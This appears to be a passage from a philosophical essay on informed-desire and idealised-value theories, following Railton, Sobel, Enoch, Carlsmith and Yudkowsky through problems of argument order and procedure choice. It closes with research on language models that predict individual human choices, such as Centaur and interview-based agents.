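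In one of Railton's examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids. The case is persuasive but easy, because both Lonnies want him to feel better and disagree only about how to do so.

The theory becomes much less plausible when the adviser has to compare whole lives. In 1994 Sobel himself argued that nobody could know from the inside what all of a person's possible lives would be like, because earlier experiences change later ones. In his example, an adviser who has already been kissed can no longer experience a kiss as someone who never has, so she can't go through all her possible first kisses in turn and compare them.

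We could try to get round this by removing her memories after each life and returning them all at the end. She would then remember thousands of lives at once, including many that were good partly because of what she didn't know. A woman who has spent her life in one village may be content partly because she has never seriously considered leaving. The adviser remembers that contentment, but she has also lived in forty cities, and she has no neutral position from which to compare those lives.

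Connie Rosati added in 1995 that how facts affect people depends on their temperament, interests and habits of attention. Learning everything would change all of these, so the fully informed adviser might have very little in common with the person she was advising. Even if we could predict her advice perfectly, the actual person could still ask why she should take it. Sobel suggested that the adviser might even see the actual person's life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and want it to end.

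Railton could answer that the adviser should want what is good for the actual person, with all her limitations. But if the definition requires an adviser who cares about the right things, it relies on a view about what is good for the person, which the adviser was meant to supply. A modelled person who has thought for ten thousand years raises the same problem. Yudkowsky's measure of distance reduces this problem by giving less weight to verdicts that present people can't understand, but this gives up some of the benefit of the extra thinking.

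### If attitudes matter, why improve them?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, questioned whether anyone who bases value on people's attitudes has a reason to improve those attitudes. His argument, which Sobel sets out in detail, uses the analogy of a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery before checking the time, because the time is a fact that the watch may get wrong. If the watch's reading *determined* the time, any reading would be correct and charging the battery would be pointless.

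The argument poses a dilemma about Fred. If his attitudes make things good for him, they can't be wrong about it, and we have no reason to replace them with better-informed ones. If they can be wrong, then something else determines what is good for him, and his attitudes are only evidence of it. Enoch considers it ad hoc to favor informed attitudes just because they give more plausible answers, since the theorist must already have decided which answers are plausible.

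Sobel replied with the example of a test to find someone's favourite ice cream. A careful tester varies the order of the flavours and makes sure that the person cleans her palate between them and is equally hungry for each. The tester doesn't know which flavour will win, so the procedure can't be designed to reach an answer chosen in advance. The precautions help her find out accurately what each flavour tastes like, but which one is best for her still depends on her liking it.

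On this account, the reason for improving Fred's information comes from his desire itself. If he wants to marry someone because of a false picture of her, his desire is directed partly at that picture. Henry Sidgwick asked in the nineteenth century what a person would desire with a "perfect forecast" of how it would feel to get it, and Sobel thinks most later theories were trying to provide such a forecast. Improving people's information also doesn't impose foreign values on them. Visitors to a town ask locals about restaurants without fearing that the answers will give them alien desires.

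Enoch had already conceded that his objection did not apply to theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary ideas about value. Sobel says several of the leading theorists do propose this. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply seems right, but it justifies only giving people an accurate picture of their options. That is enough for box B, the pineapple and the unhappy marriage. Yudkowsky's other improvements need a different defence. Fred may forecast Steve's death perfectly and still want it, so we need another reason to reduce his hatred before consulting him. Ann already has an accurate picture of the patients she could help, but her friend's argument would still change her mind. To include that argument, we have to decide that people's views after hearing an argument have more authority than their views before it, and then decide which arguments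 they should hear.

### Two arguments in either order

The order of the arguments can also matter. Suppose Ann will hear two of them, a year apart. One is her friend's argument that distance gives no reason to count one neighbour as much as ten strangers. The other is that people who drop a commitment because they can't answer a clever case against it have often regretted it, so she should not let an argument alone change a way of giving she has kept to for a year or more.

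Ann would find both convincing if nothing she had already accepted gave her a reason to resist. Let w be the number of strangers she counts as equal to one neighbour, which starts at 10.

| What Ann hears | After the first argument | After the second | Chooses between 2 patients in town and 15 abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, then warning | w = 1 | w = 1 | 15 abroad |
| Warning, then friend | w = 10 | w = 10 | 2 in town |

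In the first row, she decides to count everyone equally and gives abroad for a year. The warning then protects her new commitment. In the second row, the warning protects her old one, and when she hears her friend's argument, she admits she can't answer it but carries on as before. Both versions of Ann have heard the same arguments and know the same facts, and both are consistent and satisfied with how they reached their views. If extrapolation means finding out what Ann would want after considering both arguments, there are two answers.

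One response is to average them, but the result depends on what we average. If we use strangers per neighbour, the average of 10 and 1 is 5.5. If we use the value of a stranger as a fraction of a neighbour, the average of 0.1 and 1 is 0.55. Suppose the money can now treat 2 patients in town or 8 abroad:

2 × 5.5 = 11, which is more than 8, so Ann should choose the town

8 × 0.55 = 4.4, which is more than 2, so Ann should choose abroad

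Both averages give the two versions of Ann equal weight, and they recommend opposite things.

A more cautious procedure would act only where every order gives the same result. It would give Ann no guidance whenever her money could treat more than one but fewer than ten strangers for each neighbour, which are the cases where she needs help. In Yudkowsky's terms, her volition has spread, so the AI should keep her options open. That is sensible for humanity's long-term future, but Ann has to decide where to send this month's money.

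We could also leave out the warning, but that decides in favour of openness, which is one of the matters on which the two versions of Ann disagree. Many people would agree that a good process of reflection should not include an argument that stops people from responding to other arguments. But the warning may be true, and somebody whose friends keep talking her into things might be wise to accept it. Asking Ann to choose the order herself does not help much either, because her choice could depend on what she happened to hear last week.

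Ann's responses are invented, and the evidence from real people is limited. Slovic and Tversky's experiments on Allais's choices suggest that order may have an effect, but the experiments were small.

### Who chooses the procedure

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the general problem. Carlsmith, a philosopher who had been inclined to accept a view of this kind, begins with a robot whose utility function is written in a slot in its code. Engineers could make the robot cleverer and better informed while checking that the contents of the slot stayed the same. Humans have no such slot, and on the view he is examining, a person's values are whatever the procedure produces, so we can't choose a procedure by checking that it leaves her values unchanged.

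Carlsmith then imagines that a being with full information might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Suppose such a descendant of his shows him its ideal world, full of tiny mirrors and intricate patterns of light, and says that it can't explain their appeal to someone so limited. Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies, and the descendant tells him that the puppies would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious that he can't see, or it may have gone wrong as it was enlarged, and nothing outside the two of them settles which.

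A smaller case is more disturbing because it could happen. A novel turns almost everyone who reads it into an egoist, although it contains no false statements or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He considers the book brainwashing, but after reading it he would consider it an insight. Arbital's version of extrapolation allows more arguments only "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain", but an AI that applied this condition would have to determine whether the novel hacks its readers' brains.

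Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure and finds problems with each. If we choose without consulting the person, full information is the most natural standard, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between her values. Adding a condition such as empathy or a calm mood requires a further judgment, for instance that calm people see value more clearly than excited ones. If we use the procedure she favours now, we assume she can't be wrong about procedures, even though idealisation was meant to allow for her being wrong about her values. She may also have conflicting views about which procedure to use. If we use the procedure she would favour after idealisation, we need another procedure to find out which one that is.

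We can't escape the circle by asking for a procedure that approves of itself. A person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips will approve of the brainwashing because it made him care about paperclips. Adding more checks doesn't get us out of the circle either. If ten copies of Carlsmith think for a thousand years and ten more check every step, he can still ask why there aren't a hundred copies, or why nobody is checking the second ten.

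So the choice of procedure is a normative assumption in the same sense as Armstrong and Mindermann's. Observing Nora's meals can't show which of them are lapses. Simulating Ann's possible futures supplies far more information, because it shows how she would respond to each argument, but somebody still has to decide which of those responses count. Yudkowsky accepted this about his own plan, writing, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He gave the example of a six-month-old baby. If a machine extrapolated the baby purely from what is in the baby's mind at that age, the result might not be anything like a human adult, because the expectation that babies will grow into such adults comes from their genes and their parents.

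Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves can't fully settle what a person should value, as some people hope they can. A person can learn that she was wrong about how to achieve something she values, and she can choose to give some authority to an imagined self's conclusions. Beyond that, he thinks, she has to create her values instead of forever trying to predict them.

This is less damaging to practical proposals than it sounds, because many reasonable procedures could disagree about Ann's donations and still agree about much else. Carlsmith, for instance, doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium. Such overlap is more useful for ruling out futures than for choosing the best one. It therefore supports Yudkowsky's idea of requiring less agreement for a veto much more than it supports building a machine to maximise one detailed function.

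### Models that predict ordinary choices

Even with an agreed procedure, someone would need a model of the person to run through it. The closest systems are language models that imitate human choices. The best known is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained an open language model with 70 billion parameters on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Given the instructions and a participant's earlier choices, Centaur predicts the next one. For participants it had not been trained on, its predictions were better in almost every experiment than those of the specialised models psychologists had built for those tasks. It could also predict choices in the two-step game when the story was about magic carpets, although its training data had included only the version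 with spaceships.

Critics accepted Centaur's predictions but doubted that it works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven. This difference matters a good deal for extrapolation, which depends on the model responding to unfamiliar conditions as a person would, though it may not matter for predicting the next choice in an experiment.

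Centaur models participants in general, as they behave in short experiments. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to model particular individuals. An AI interviewer asked 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for roughly two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as the person interviewed would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

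On a standard survey of social attitudes, the models gave the participant's own answer about 69 per cent of the time. The participants matched their own earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the result that Park and colleagues emphasise:

0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 0.85

Models given only basic facts such as age, sex and political views scored about 0.71, so the interviews helped, but much of the accuracy did not depend on knowing the individual. The models also predicted behaviour in economic games less accurately than they predicted survey answers. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran a larger set of tests, comparing people with language-model "twins" in 19 studies. Each person's answers correlated with their twin's at only about 0.2 on average.

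These systems could be useful for the same purposes as patient preference predictors, but they are not evidence that anyone can predict what a person would think after long reflection. A model could predict Ann's and Ben's donations perfectly without showing which of them the friend's argument would persuade, and more accuracy on the same kind of question would not help.

Park and colleagues' scoring method even removes some of the relevant evidence. Dividing by 0.81 treats the changes in people's answers over two weeks as a limit on how well anyone could predict them. Many of those changes were probably careless or random. But if a participant thought about a question during those two weeks and changed her mind, her new answer was a small example of real extrapolation, and the score doesn't distinguish it from a careless change.

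A language model can write a long deliberation in Ann's style that ends in a conclusion. But its training includes many essays by people who changed their minds about giving to strangers, so it may produce the conclusion that people usually reach in print, whether or not Ann would reach it. Researchers could test this by giving several hundred people the same argument, asking for their views before and after a month of thinking about it, and checking whether the models predicted who changed their minds. They could also vary the order of two arguments. This would test predictions about a month of reflection, but nobody has finished the kind of deliberation Yudkowsky and Christiano have in mind, so predictions about its outcome can't yet be checked.
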